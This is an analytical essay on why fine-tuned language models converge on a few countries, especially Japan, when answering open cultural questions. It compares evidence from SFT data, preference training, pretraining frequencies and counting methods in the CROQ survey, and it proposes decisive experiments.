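SFT does not have to narrow a model's answers. It uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so training on data that covers a wide range of countries should produce answers that do too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be either less varied or more varied than the data they are meant to imitate, and that fine-tuning can correct both errors. The content of the data is therefore a more likely cause of narrowing than the training procedure.

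In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) come closest to counting the countries in Olmo 3's tuning data. They used a language model to label 1.51 million of the 2.15 million prompts in the SFT data for the chat version. About 12% of the labelled prompts had cultural content, compared with 65% of the texts in a sample from CulturaX, a multilingual collection of web pages. One reason is that 42% of the prompts were about mathematics. A small number of places account for a disproportionate share of the cultural examples.

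India, however, is the most common place in those prompts. The finished chat model named Japan 478 times in CROQ and India 89 times, so the prompts alone don't predict which country it names most. India's lead may also have little to do with customs, because the labels cover tasks such as translation. For example, a request to translate a title into Brazilian Portuguese counts as a cultural prompt about Brazil.

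Sahu and colleagues labelled only the prompts, but the answers probably matter more. If a prompt asks for a description of a festival and names no country, the model learns its default from the place the answer describes. Nobody appears to have published a count of the countries in Olmo 3's SFT answers, though the data are public.

There also appears to be no country count for Tülu 3, the institute's earlier tuning data, which it adapted for OLMo 2. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) sorts Tülu 3's 939,344 examples by type, such as mathematics, coding and safety, but not by place. Ryan and colleagues counted languages in the still older Tülu 2 data and found that 1.6% of the examples were in Japanese and 1.8% in Korean, so that dataset at least had no unusual amount of Japanese text.

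Even a full count might not settle the question, because a model can learn a strong habit from a few examples. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models, including Olmo 3's reasoning version, for 20,000 stories. At least one of just 11 words, among them "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. They then searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and found the words in only about 3,000 of 78,958 stories. The share rose from 3% of the stories in the SFT data to 8% in the preference data and 11% in the reinforcement learning data. Japan could likewise have become a frequent answer without being common in the data, perhaps because it appears in the kind of answer that preference training rewards.

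Hamilton and Mimno also report a finding that may help explain why answers concentrate on Japan. Fan fiction based on Japanese media was one of the main topics among the post-training stories, along with video games and American cartoons. About three-quarters of the stories derive from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, so their topics largely reflect what users asked for. This is weak evidence that anime fan fiction leads a model to choose Japan when the question is about neighbours or public health, but a researcher could test the idea by removing the fan fiction and repeating the training.

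Models may also inherit the preference from the chatbots that wrote their training answers. The first round of SFT for Olmo 3 used answers from two models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and raised the number of references to Japan from 35 to 453. In the main CROQ survey, the later models from Alibaba and DeepSeek were among the three that favoured Japan most strongly over the United States. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini named the United States slightly more often than Japan. OLMo 2 7B, whose tuning data include conversations with ChatGPT, also came to favour the United States.

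Copying would produce this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. OLMo 2 32B had similar tuning data but named the two countries about equally often after SFT. The survey also didn't include QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1, though it would be easy to test them with the same questions. Copying could explain how the preference for Japan spreads from one model to the next, but the preference must have arisen some other way in the first chatbot that had it.

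Preference training is one way this could happen, because people tend to like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this tendency typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They studied 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct, and found that the raters tended to rate the more predictable answer as more helpful. They measured predictability by the probability a base model gave each answer, and the result held with two different base models.

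Zhang and colleagues then work out how this bias affects a trained model. They write the reward for an answer as its true quality plus α log *p*, where *p* is the base model's probability for the answer and α is the strength of the raters' bias. They estimate α at 0.57 and 0.65. Preference training raises the reward but applies a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. If several answers are equally good, the trained model's probability for each one is proportional to *p* raised to the power γ, where γ = 1 + α/β. Any such bias makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to likely ones. For example, if a base model chooses Japan 60% of the time, India 30% and Ghana 10%, then with γ = 2 the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%.

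This mechanism suits open cultural questions, which have many equally good answers. But in its simplest form it doesn't match the CROQ figures. It strengthens whatever the base model already prefers, and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B named India most often, 200 times compared with 164 for Japan. After tuning, it named Japan 407 times and India 121. The formula applies to each question separately, so the totals could still fit if Japan was narrowly ahead on many questions and India far ahead on a few. Counts for individual questions would show whether that was so. The timing is also a problem, because in the Allen Institute's models most of the change came before preference training began.

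Raters might also favour particular countries, whether or not the answers are familiar. Ryan and colleagues tested this on Starling, a chat model trained with a separate reward model that scores its answers. For 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, they had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. For the countries that also appeared in a 2017 Gallup poll, its ranking closely matched the opinions of American adults, with a correlation of 0.926. Japan came third in that group, behind the United Kingdom and Canada. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's ratings, so these preferences did not come directly from American raters.

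The chat model, however, hardly adopted the ranking, and its preferences among countries stayed close to those of its Mistral base model. Ryan and colleagues infer that a reward model has little influence on subjects that the preference training doesn't cover. On this reasoning, a liking for Japan among raters would affect answers to open cultural questions only if the preference data contained enough such questions. Sahu and colleagues found that about 18% of the prompts in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, have some cultural content, but their count doesn't show how many leave the country unspecified.

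## The view that pretraining creates the concentration and tuning reveals it

The other explanation is that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only brings out preferences the base model already has. Fortier and colleagues argue for this, but they tested metaphors, not places, so applying their argument to Japan means assuming that preferences for places arise the same way.

The researchers first compared two Olmo 3 models and two Tülu 3 models at successive stages of tuning. They gave each model 100 open-ended prompts, 50 times each, and measured how similar in meaning the answers to each prompt were. The prompts came from the Artificial Hivemind study, which had already found that models give similar answers to them. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.81 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and later stages raised it only to between 0.81 and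 0.84. Preference training therefore can't be the main source of the sameness. But the comparison left out base models, which need special prompts, so it couldn't show whether SFT creates the sameness or reveals it.

### Planting metaphors in the tuning data

To find out, Fortier and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B themselves. Their SFT set had 950 general examples and 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y". None of the metaphors was about the five test topics, which were time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They then asked the trained model for 100 metaphors on each topic and recorded each metaphor's vehicle, the thing it compares the topic to.

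The metaphors for hope were varied, but one metaphor was clearly the most common for each of the other four topics. Time was compared to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. None of these comparisons appeared in the 30 examples, so the researchers infer that they came from pretraining and that learning the format was enough to reveal them.

Next they added one metaphor for each topic to the SFT set and trained the model again. When the added metaphor used the vehicle that was already most common, that vehicle's share rose to 48–92%, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common, that vehicle's share was only 1–12%. They also tried implausible food metaphors, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", but none became common in the model's answers. The model still chose a river in 48% of its answers when the prompt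 for a metaphor about time matched the training example word for word.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their own follow-up weakens the claim that it cannot introduce one. The model learned the sandwich metaphor once the SFT set contained five to seven copies of it, which was less than 1% of the examples, although training passed over the whole set 14 times. The researchers reply that even one copy is a strong intervention, because models converge on many answers that never appear in their tuning data. But a real SFT set can have millions of examples, and far more than seven of them could plausibly describe Japan.

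The experiment also measured the model's preferences after some tuning, so "most common" means most common after training on the 30 metaphors, which the researchers had generated with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The model may have learned some of Claude's preferences along with the format.

### Making a base model answer like an assistant

The more direct evidence comes from base models with no added training. Fortier and colleagues had three of them (Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B) complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". In a second version, three well-known metaphors came first, such as "Life is a journey with no final destination". In a third, the prompt opened with "Sure! Happy to help."

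With the plain prompt, Llama compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. With the friendly opening, 87% of its metaphors for time used a river. Olmo and Qwen used a thief instead, in 85% and 76% of cases. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. For the four topics other than time, the most common metaphor had a lower share, between 16% and 56%.

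Adding four polite words to the prompt thus made a base model's answers converge much as a tuned model's do, without any change to its weights. This is good evidence that the capacity for repetitive answers exists before tuning. Part of the difference between the two prompts may come from the measurement, since the plain prompt produced sentences in many forms and the researchers' program often could not identify the vehicle.

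The preferences may not come from human writing. Web text now includes many chatbot conversations, and Olmo 3's base model also had instruction data in its midtraining. A base model that continues a typical chatbot opening such as "Sure! Happy to help" may therefore be imitating earlier tuned models. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 converged with less prompting than the other models possibly because its pretraining included more instruction-style text. If so, a model would acquire the preference during pretraining, but from text shaped by an earlier model's tuning.

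### From metaphors to countries

The argument holds for countries only if a base model already favours Japan under some prompt, as Llama favours the river. This is possible, but nobody appears to have given a base model open cultural questions with an assistant-style opening.

If this view is right, SFT data that mention no countries must be enough to reveal the preference for a few countries. This is also untested, because all the published SFT sets contain some cultural material.

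Finally, the view requires tuning to strengthen countries the base model already favours and do little for the rest. Japan would qualify, since it was among the most common answers in most of the base models that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested. But the SFT data could still contribute to the concentration. A single example was enough to amplify a favoured vehicle, so a modest number of examples about Japan might amplify Japan.

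The averages from CROQ are hard to explain if tuning only amplifies frequencies already present in the base models. Japan and India had almost the same number of references in the base models, 148 and 146, but 341 and 92 after tuning. Simple amplification would have kept them about equal. Missing answers don't explain the gap, because India's share of the usable answers also fell by about half, from 14% to 7%.

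The formula of Zhang and colleagues, which raises each answer's probability to a power, cannot explain how tuning changed the number of references to each country. Turning Japan's ratio to India from 148 to 146 into 341 to 92 would take a power of about 96. At that strength the United States, with 299 references before tuning, would have taken almost every answer, but its average rose only to 343. Raising probabilities to a power also keeps them in the same order, yet India was ahead of Japan in three of the base models and level with it in a fourth, while Japan was ahead in all eight tuned models.

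The clearest counterexample is China in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. The base version named China 32 times, less often than Italy, France or Germany, while the tuned version named it 310 times, more often than the United States. Alibaba's tuning evidently made China a much more frequent answer even though it started at a lower rank than the sixth-ranked vehicle in the metaphor experiment, whose use barely increased after one example.

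Amplification might still occur on individual questions, where the totals wouldn't show it. But existing frequency, at least as the base models' totals measure it, can't be the whole explanation.

### Could a base model have several preferences?

Fortier and colleagues answer this kind of objection by suggesting that a base model may hold several competing associations, and that the prompt or the SFT data determines which one appears. If so, a base model could favour India when it completes a list of questions and answers, and Japan when it writes as a helpful assistant.

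Their metaphors do behave in this way. With the friendly opening, the Llama base model preferred a time machine for nostalgia, a bridge for language and a light for hope. After the light SFT, it preferred a photograph, a map and a compass for these three of the five topics. The worked examples also affected the metaphors. When the three opening examples were about tides, storms and droughts, the answers moved towards mist, seeds and fog. After three very familiar examples, 82% of Llama's metaphors for time used a river. After three less conventional ones, only 27% did, and the rest compared time to things that included 26 other images.

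This matters for CROQ because its base models were also given worked examples. The two cultural examples were both about religion, and one described its country as having "a diverse religious landscape". If themes carry over from examples to answers, these may have raised the base models' count for India. The tuned Olmo models still favoured Japan when Fernandez de Landa and colleagues gave them the same examples, so the tuned preference persisted when the prompt changed. The reverse test would have base models answer CROQ's questions after "Sure! Happy to help". This would show whether they favour Japan in the assistant's role, and it would require no training.

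Without such a test, the reply fits any result, since one could say that the base model had a hidden preference for whichever country rose after tuning. The reply also overlaps considerably with the opposing view. If the SFT data select which preference users see, then changing the data should change which country the answers favour, which is close to what Fernandez de Landa and colleagues believe.

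*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which studies other kinds of choice, suggests that both processes occur. The researchers followed Olmo 3 7B through its training with 4,442 prompts such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They gave the model each prompt 30 times directly, then asked for the same choice in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They call a bias deep if one answer dominates the direct replies and usually returns in the everyday settings, and shallow if it dominates only the direct replies.

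Deep biases affected 9.8% of the prompts in the base model, 10.8% after SFT and 12.6% at the end of training. Shallow biases rose from 8.0% to 25.0% and then 38.9%. The base model had the same favourite answer in 62% of cases among the deepest biases after SFT, compared with 21% among the shallowest. The most robust preferences therefore tend to come from pretraining, while tuning adds many that depend on the wording.

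Vo and colleagues also found cases in which SFT seems to have introduced a new preference. When asked for a random number, the base model answered 1 every time. After SFT it answered 42 in 73% of replies, and the SFT data contain a request for a random number with the answer 42. The model's favourite big cat also changed from the lion to the tiger, and the data contain a matching example. Such matches are rare and don't prove that the example caused the change, but they are evidence against a general rule that SFT can't introduce a preference.

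Japan does not fit neatly into either category because it recurs across many subjects and languages, as expected of a deep bias, but most of its lead in English appears only after tuning.

Earlier research on conceptual diversity is weaker evidence here than its conclusion suggests. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) used ten models with 7 billion parameters to simulate groups of people. One task asked each simulated person twice which colour they associated with each of 199 words. Another asked which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. On the colour task, a group counted as diverse if answers varied more between members than between each member's two attempts. Preference-tuned models generally produced less diverse groups than their counterparts without that tuning, and no model matched real people on the colour task.

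However, four of the five comparisons were between two fine-tuned models. The fifth included a base model, Llama 2, which the researchers dropped from both tasks because it gave so many invalid answers. The results show that preference training can narrow a model further after other tuning, but not whether the earlier narrowing came from SFT or from pretraining.

### Countries in the pretraining text

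If pretraining creates the concentration, the training text should contain some sign of it. Base models learn how often countries appear in that text. In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) counted mentions of 127 countries in the Pile, a large English text collection. They compared the counts with the probabilities that GPT-NeoX, a base model trained on the Pile, gave each country after phrases such as "I live in".

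The erasure score adds up how badly a model underestimates the countries it predicts at less than a third of the expected rate. GPT-NeoX scored 0.46 when the expected rate was based on the number of English speakers in each country, but only 0.08 when it was based on how often the training text mentions each country, so the model reproduced the text's frequencies fairly closely. However, the prompt concerns where someone lives, and English text can often mention a country as a home without often using it as an example of cuisine or dance.

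Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) study culture more directly in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They asked OLMo-7B, an early model from the Allen Institute, to complete sentences about what a neighbour of a given nationality eats or wears, for 110 cultures. They then searched its pretraining text for documents linking each food or garment to the culture. India and Japan were among the five cultures for which the model had memorised the most foods from such documents, along with Mexico, Morocco and Nigeria.

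Items from cultures that appear often in the pretraining text also turn up in answers about other cultures. For example, the model named kimonos when asked about South Koreans and biryani when asked about Pakistanis. For clothing, the correlation between a culture's number of relevant documents and how often its items appeared in answers about other cultures was 0.76. Pretraining could plausibly produce regional concentration in this way, but the effect would favour India as well as Japan. The model also memorised many foods from Morocco and Nigeria, yet neither is among the 12 countries that models named most often in CROQ, so memorising many of a country's foods is not enough to make it a default.

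Other evidence mostly points to the United States. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that C4, a widely used English web collection, leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted the countries mentioned in the captions of five image collections. The United States came first in four and Iceland in the fifth. A country's share of mentions correlated with its share of world GDP, at 0.78 on average. However, captions are a poor substitute for the full text that chatbots learn from. Japan and India also now have economies of similar size, so GDP alone would not explain a difference between them.

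English text may therefore explain quite well why the United States leads in the base models' results and Japan and India are level. It doesn't yet explain why Japan pulls ahead after tuning. Fortier and colleagues also report from a preliminary analysis that frequency in the pretraining text can't by itself predict which answers models converge on.

How often a country appears in certain kinds of pretraining text may matter more than how often it appears overall. Travel guides and articles that explain customs to outsiders resemble a chatbot's answers more than news reports do, and they may feature Japan unusually often. If so, training a model to write as an assistant would lead it to draw more on text where Japan is prominent. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by counting mentions of each country separately in explanatory writing and in other English text.

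### An experiment that could decide

The most informative test would train one base model separately on four SFT sets that share the same general examples but differ in the countries they mention. Three of the sets would also share the same cultural questions, with answers of equal length and quality. Most of these answers would be about Japan in the first set and about India in the second, while the third would spread them evenly over many countries. The fourth set would replace the cultural questions and answers with examples on subjects that involve no country. Each trained model would then answer CROQ in the usual chat format.

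| SFT set | If tuning reveals a preference from pretraining | If the tuning data create the preference |
|---|---|---|
| No countries | Japan rises | Little change from the base model |
| Even spread | Japan rises | Answers become more even |
| Mostly India | Japan rises despite the data | India rises and Japan does not |
| Mostly Japan | Japan rises | Japan rises |

The set without countries matters most, because any rise in references to Japan could not come from examples about Japan. The set that favours Japan would show how strongly the model responds to examples, for comparison with the Indian set, but it can't separate the two views.

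People should write the answers, since answers from a chatbot could carry over its preferences in less visible ways. The researchers would also need to identify the base model's hidden preference before seeing the result, by testing it with both a question-and-answer prompt and an assistant-style opening. Several training runs per set would show how much the countries named in the answers vary by chance.

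None of this would need much compute at a small scale. Fortier and colleagues' training runs each took about three hours on a single graphics processor. Schwöbel and colleagues have shown that brief fine-tuning can shift a model's country probabilities. They trained a small GPT-2 model to match the distribution of English speakers, and the improvement carried over to prompts it had not seen, although less well when the verb was new. However, they optimised directly for the target distribution, whereas ordinary SFT only supplies examples.

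A small SFT set might still affect a model differently from one with millions of examples. Researchers could use the Allen Institute's public data to run a larger experiment, removing or replacing the cultural examples in Olmo 3's SFT set and repeating the training.

The result could easily fall between the two predictions. Japan might rise a little without examples and much more with them. In that case, the useful measure would be how many examples each country needs to reach the same share of answers. If India needed five times as many as Japan, pretraining would have given Japan an advantage, but a developer could offset it by choosing different data.

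## The view that much of the concentration comes from how it is measured

Some of the concentration may come from the way researchers count, and an experiment on the training data would be worth running only if the concentration were real. Schaeffer and colleagues make this argument about similar answers in general, and conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish that language models have converged on the same ideas. They didn't study countries, and nobody appears to have published the same criticism of the country counts, but CROQ's tables are detailed enough to redo the counts. Japan's rise after tuning holds up well. The general loss of variety is less clear than it appears from the published scores, and on freer tasks the preference for Japan mostly disappears.

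### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gathered about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as a request to write a motto for a self-help page. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and used an embedding model to measure how similar the replies were. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

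In 79% of cases, a model's 50 replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were almost as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82 on average. Two of Alibaba's models once produced the same motto word for word.

The researchers compared these figures with the scores for pairs of replies to different requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this baseline is far too low. A blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air share no subject, so they get a low score whoever writes them. Two people's replies to the same request would presumably score well above 0.2 too. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the comparison as a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline".

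A fairer comparison uses replies that answer the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor that calls time a river and another that calls it a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the original replies of 43 of the models and sorted them by idea in two ways. A clustering algorithm grouped the replies to 50 requests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 labelled the main idea of replies to 15 requests. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72 when sorted by clustering and 0.70 when sorted by label. The original study treated similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and 32% and 20% of these pairs, respectively, scored above that level.

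An effect remains after this correction. Among all pairs of replies to the same request, 61% scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. (The 61% comes from a test with a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the rate with ordinary sampling was at least as high.) Models therefore do seem to repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity is what any two replies to one request have in common. The correction may even be too large, because models wrote all the replies used to set the new baseline, so any style they share counts as normal similarity.

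Neither paper compares models with people. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that keeps doing so could be reproducing a human habit faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but dropped the answers because they suspected chatbots had written most of them.

### Which criticisms apply to countries

The main criticism doesn't apply to CROQ, because its country counts don't use similarity scores. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues identified the country in each answer, much as Schaeffer and colleagues identified what each metaphor compared time to. Such counts can reveal more concentration than similarity scores do. Jiang and colleagues had described the metaphors about time as two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the replies of the 43 models and found that 90% used a river and 3% used weaving.

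Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it made the problem look worse than a typical topic would. CROQ is less open to this objection because it covers 66 subtopics.

However, counts can change depending on how replies with several answers are treated. In Schaeffer and colleagues' newer set of 750 metaphors, 132 replies offered several comparisons and 617 settled on one. The effective number was 6.2 when every comparison was counted, but 1.9 among those 617. CROQ's results depend on similar choices, including how to treat answers that name several places or none, and which score to use for the spread.

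### Recounting the countries

CROQ's main score for the spread is normalised entropy. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues don't give a formula, but the usual one is

*E* = *H* / ln *N*

where *H* is the entropy and *N* is the number of different countries the model names. Because *N* is in the denominator, the score can fall when the answers become more varied. Take the earlier example of 60 references to Japan, 20 to the United States, and 10 each to India and France, which has an entropy of 1.09 and a normalised entropy of 0.79. Now suppose that Japan and the United States each lose five references, and ten new countries get one each. The entropy rises to 1.53, since the references are more spread out. But ln *N* rises faster, from ln 4 to ln 14, and the normalised entropy falls to 0.58.

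The effective number of countries doesn't have this problem, and readers can calculate it from the published scores by raising *N* to the power of *E*. In the example, it rises from 3.0 to 4.6.

The difference matters for CROQ because six of the eight tuned models named more places than their base versions. The table converts the scores and recounts the references for the English questions. Each arrow points from the base model's figure to the tuned model's. The two middle columns divide the references to each country by the number of answers that named a usable place. The last column gives the combined share of Japan and the United States in all references to the 12 countries for which the researchers published counts.

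| Model | Effective number of countries | Japan, per 100 usable answers | United States, per 100 usable answers | Both, as a share of 12 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 → 30 | 17 → 31 | 15 → 30 | 29% → 71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 → 29 | 44 → 32 | 36 → 25 | 35% → 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24 → 33 | 10 → 21 | 25 → 17 | 47% → 55% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29 → 40 | 8 → 19 | 16 → 22 | 38% → 66% |
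| Mistral 7B | 39 → 24 | 8 → 18 | 12 → 44 | 34% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35 → 22 | 9 → 25 | 36 → 23 | 56% → 55% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25 → 18 | 17 → 37 | 37 → 19 | 64% → 68% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 27 → 18 | 16 → 26 | 53 → 29 | 63% → 63% |

The effective number falls in six models, and from 33 to 27 on average. It rises in both Gemma models, including Gemma 2 27B, whose normalised entropy fell. That model's answers included 80 places before tuning and 154 afterwards, while its combined references to Japan and the United States rose from 302 to 535. Users became more likely to get one of the two leading countries, but the remaining answers covered more places. Whether this counts as more or less concentration depends on whether one cares about the most common answers or the whole range.

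The same conversion can be applied to the Allen Institute's models, which have a separate version for each training stage. The effective number fell during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in all four, most steeply in OLMo 2 7B, where it went from 49 to 24. This supports the view that SFT concentrates the answers. But in OLMo 2 32B it fell from the base model's 31 to 26, then rose to 37 in the final model. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues write that the later stages only marginally reduce the effect of SFT, but that isn't true of this model when measured by the effective number.

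Missing answers also distort the raw counts, because base models gave no usable place for far more questions than tuned models did. Per usable answer, the average rate for the United States changes little, from 28% before tuning to 26% after, while Japan's nearly doubles, from 14% to 26%. The American rate rises in three models, compared with four in the raw counts. Japan's rises in seven, all but Llama 3.1 70B.

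That exception probably comes from how the references were counted. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave no usable place in 783 of its 1,320 answers. The other 537 contained at least 1,221 references to countries, more than two per answer, because the judge could list up to five places for each. After seeing four questions with answers, a base model will often continue with new questions of its own unless the program stops it, and each of these could add a country. If that happened here, some of the references come from questions the model made up. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 72B also have more references than usable answers.

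Comparing references with references, as in the last column, avoids this problem. On that basis Japan's share rises in all eight models, including Llama 3.1 70B, where it goes from 19% to 40%. The American share rises in the same four models as in the raw counts. The two countries' combined share rises by at least 28 percentage points in the Llama models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 27B. It rises little or not at all in the Qwen models, because Japan's gains roughly match American losses.

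So the increase for Japan doesn't depend on the counting method. The claim that tuning pushes models towards both Japan and the United States is true of only half the models. In all three of Alibaba's models, Japan gained while the United States lost, and Japan overtook the United States in the two smaller ones.

### Prompts, settings and the judge

Part of the change could still come from using different prompts for the base and tuned versions. The researchers checked this on only three of the Allen Institute's models, so their results can't show how much the prompt contributed to the changes in Llama, Gemma, Mistral or Qwen.

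The researchers also left out replies in which a base model copied a country from the worked examples in its prompt. This is sensible, but it can make the model's answers look more evenly spread across countries than they were. A model that copied an example country several hundred times gave highly concentrated answers, even if only because of the prompt. The exclusion probably didn't affect Japan's figures. Every base model has a count for each of the 12 main countries, so the researchers can't have excluded any of them throughout.

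Sampling settings, which control how often a model departs from its most likely next word, are a less obvious problem. The researchers ran every model only at its default settings because most users do the same. If a tuned model's defaults allow fewer departures than its base version's, its answers will concentrate more even when the underlying probabilities are the same. Each model also answered each question only once in a given language, so the researchers can't tell how much its choice varies between attempts. Repeating a few hundred questions at several settings would address both problems.

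The use of a single judge, GPT-4o mini, is a smaller concern. Its reported accuracy of 98% is slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best of three sets of instructions using the same 264 answers they used to measure accuracy. The other two sets scored 91% and 94%. In a harder test, where the judge also had to extract any region within a country, accuracy was 95% overall and 86% in Basque. But recognising the word "Japan" in an English answer is easy. Judge errors could account for Japan's rise only if the judge missed Japan in about half of the base models' answers that mentioned it, or wrongly reported it in a similar share of the tuned models' answers. The reported check doesn't cover base models separately, so it would be worth reading a sample of their longer, messier replies.

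### No human answers to compare with

Nobody has put CROQ's questions to people, and the *Artificial Hivemind* study has the same gap. Normalised entropy compares a model's answers with an even spread over the countries it names, which no person would produce. People's answers might be more concentrated than chatbots' answers. In the survey of American undergraduates that Parikh used for comparison, 66% named the United States when asked for a country, whereas Japan accounts for 27% of the chatbots' English answers in CROQ.

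But people in different places would concentrate on different countries. If a thousand people in each of 20 countries answered the dance question, most would probably describe a dance from home, and the pooled answers would cover at least 20 countries fairly evenly. A chatbot draws its answers to all of these people from the same probabilities, apart from the effect of the language they write in. A useful human baseline would therefore need to record both how concentrated answers are within each country and how much they vary between countries.

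The comparison of base and tuned models depends less on human data, because each base model is the reference for its tuned version. Human answers would show whether 27% is an unusual share for Japan, but they wouldn't change the finding that tuning increased that share.

### When nobody tells the model to choose a place

The instruction to choose a place may contribute more to the measured concentration than any of the counting problems. A model that has to pick a country is answering a question about countries as well as one about dance or food. Its answers may favour places with distinctive and well-known traditions, such as Japan. Without the instruction, it could give a general answer or one that assumes a setting without naming it.

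Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, used a task closer to ordinary writing. They asked seven models for texts of about 50 words, such as one about a person having dinner. The six topics included clothing, books and music. Some prompts named no country, nationality or location. A program then extracted the dishes, garments, titles and other items from each text and looked up their country of origin in Wikidata, a public database.

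One of the models was the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which named Japan 407 times in its answers to CROQ's 1,320 English questions. With the neutral English prompts, 3.8% of the items in its texts came from Italy, 0.8% from Mexico, 0.4% from the United States and none from Japan. Items from Japan made up 8.9% when the prompt was in Japanese, but at most 0.7% in each of the other 12 languages.

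This method can detect little, as the low percentages show, because most items, such as a cup of tea or a shirt, have no particular country of origin. Italy's lead may reflect how common Italian dishes are around the world rather than scenes being set in Italy. Still, a strong general preference for Japan should have produced at least some Japanese food or clothing in English, and the comparison uses the same model throughout.

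Newer models show a similar result when they write stories. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write about 650,000 stories of around 200 words in ten languages. Each prompt combined one of 36 situations, such as playing chess or going to a job interview, with one of 79 traits for the main character, such as being retired or living in a city. The models filled in the rest of the character's background. Three other models then recorded details from each story, including the region the character came from.

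In the English stories with an identifiable origin, 37% of the characters came from Latin America, 33% from North America, 7% from Southern Asia, 4% from Europe and 2.5% from East Asia. The prompts probably specified the origin of at least half of the East Asian characters, because 11 of the 79 traits are regions of origin and each region is therefore assigned to 1.3% of the stories.

As in CROQ, the language of the prompt made a large difference to where the characters came from. Southern Asia accounted for 84% of the characters in Hindi, and Latin America for 80% in Portuguese and 67% in Spanish. In Chinese, 47% came from East Asia and 17% from North America. Origins were more mixed in French, with 31% from Europe and 24% from northern Africa.

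Le Jeune and colleagues call the Latin American share in English surprisingly high, and suggest that tuning may put extra emphasis on Americans of Latin American origin. The prompt may also contribute, because it includes an instruction to reveal details of the character's background and lists ethnicity, geographic origin and immigration status as possibilities. One of the situations is applying for food stamps, an American welfare programme. Many of the Latin American characters may therefore be immigrants living in the United States, in which case the share of English stories set there would be higher than 33%.

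Unlike CROQ, this task doesn't tell the model to pick a country, though it still encourages the model to give the character an origin. The subjects also differ, and a story about a car accident gives less reason to mention Japan than a question about traditional crafts does. The results show that Japan isn't the default for everything a chatbot writes in English, but not whether it would remain the default for CROQ's questions without the instruction to choose a country.

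### Defaults in social norms

Tests of social norms also produce different defaults, usually the United States. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured how much adding a country's name to a prompt changed the internal state of three models, meaning the numbers a model computes as it reads the prompt. Of the 75 countries tested, the United States changed this state least in all three models, as if it were already the default. The more a country's name changed the state, the more it improved the model's answers about that country's norms, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65.

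*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked models to rate how appropriate various behaviours were in 150 scenarios. When the prompt named no society, each model's ratings closely matched those it gave for the United States. These default ratings were not especially close to what Americans had said in surveys. Among 90 surveyed societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest, depending on the model. The default thus reflects the norms each model attributes to Americans, which can differ from their actual norms.

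A third test contradicts the first two. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) added an "I am from ..." phrase to a neutral conversation and recorded how often the answers to subjective questions changed. Few changes would suggest that the model already assumed the stated culture. The United States was never the culture with the fewest changes, and for Qwen-32B and Gemma-31B it had the most. The margins of error are wide, and a model might change its answer because it reacts strongly to a stated nationality, whatever it had assumed before.

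Some studies also couldn't have found a preference for Japan. Mor-Lan and colleagues score factual answers by checking only for the American answer and the local ones, so they would miss a Japanese answer to a question in French.

A simple experiment could separate the effect of the instruction from that of the subject. Researchers would put CROQ's questions to the same models twice, with and without the instruction to choose a place, and have readers record any country that each answer names or assumes. If Japan's share in English fell from 27% to a few per cent without the instruction, the preference would mainly concern which country a model picks when asked for an example. If the share stayed high, the subjects of the stories and dinner scenes would explain why the preference did not appear there.

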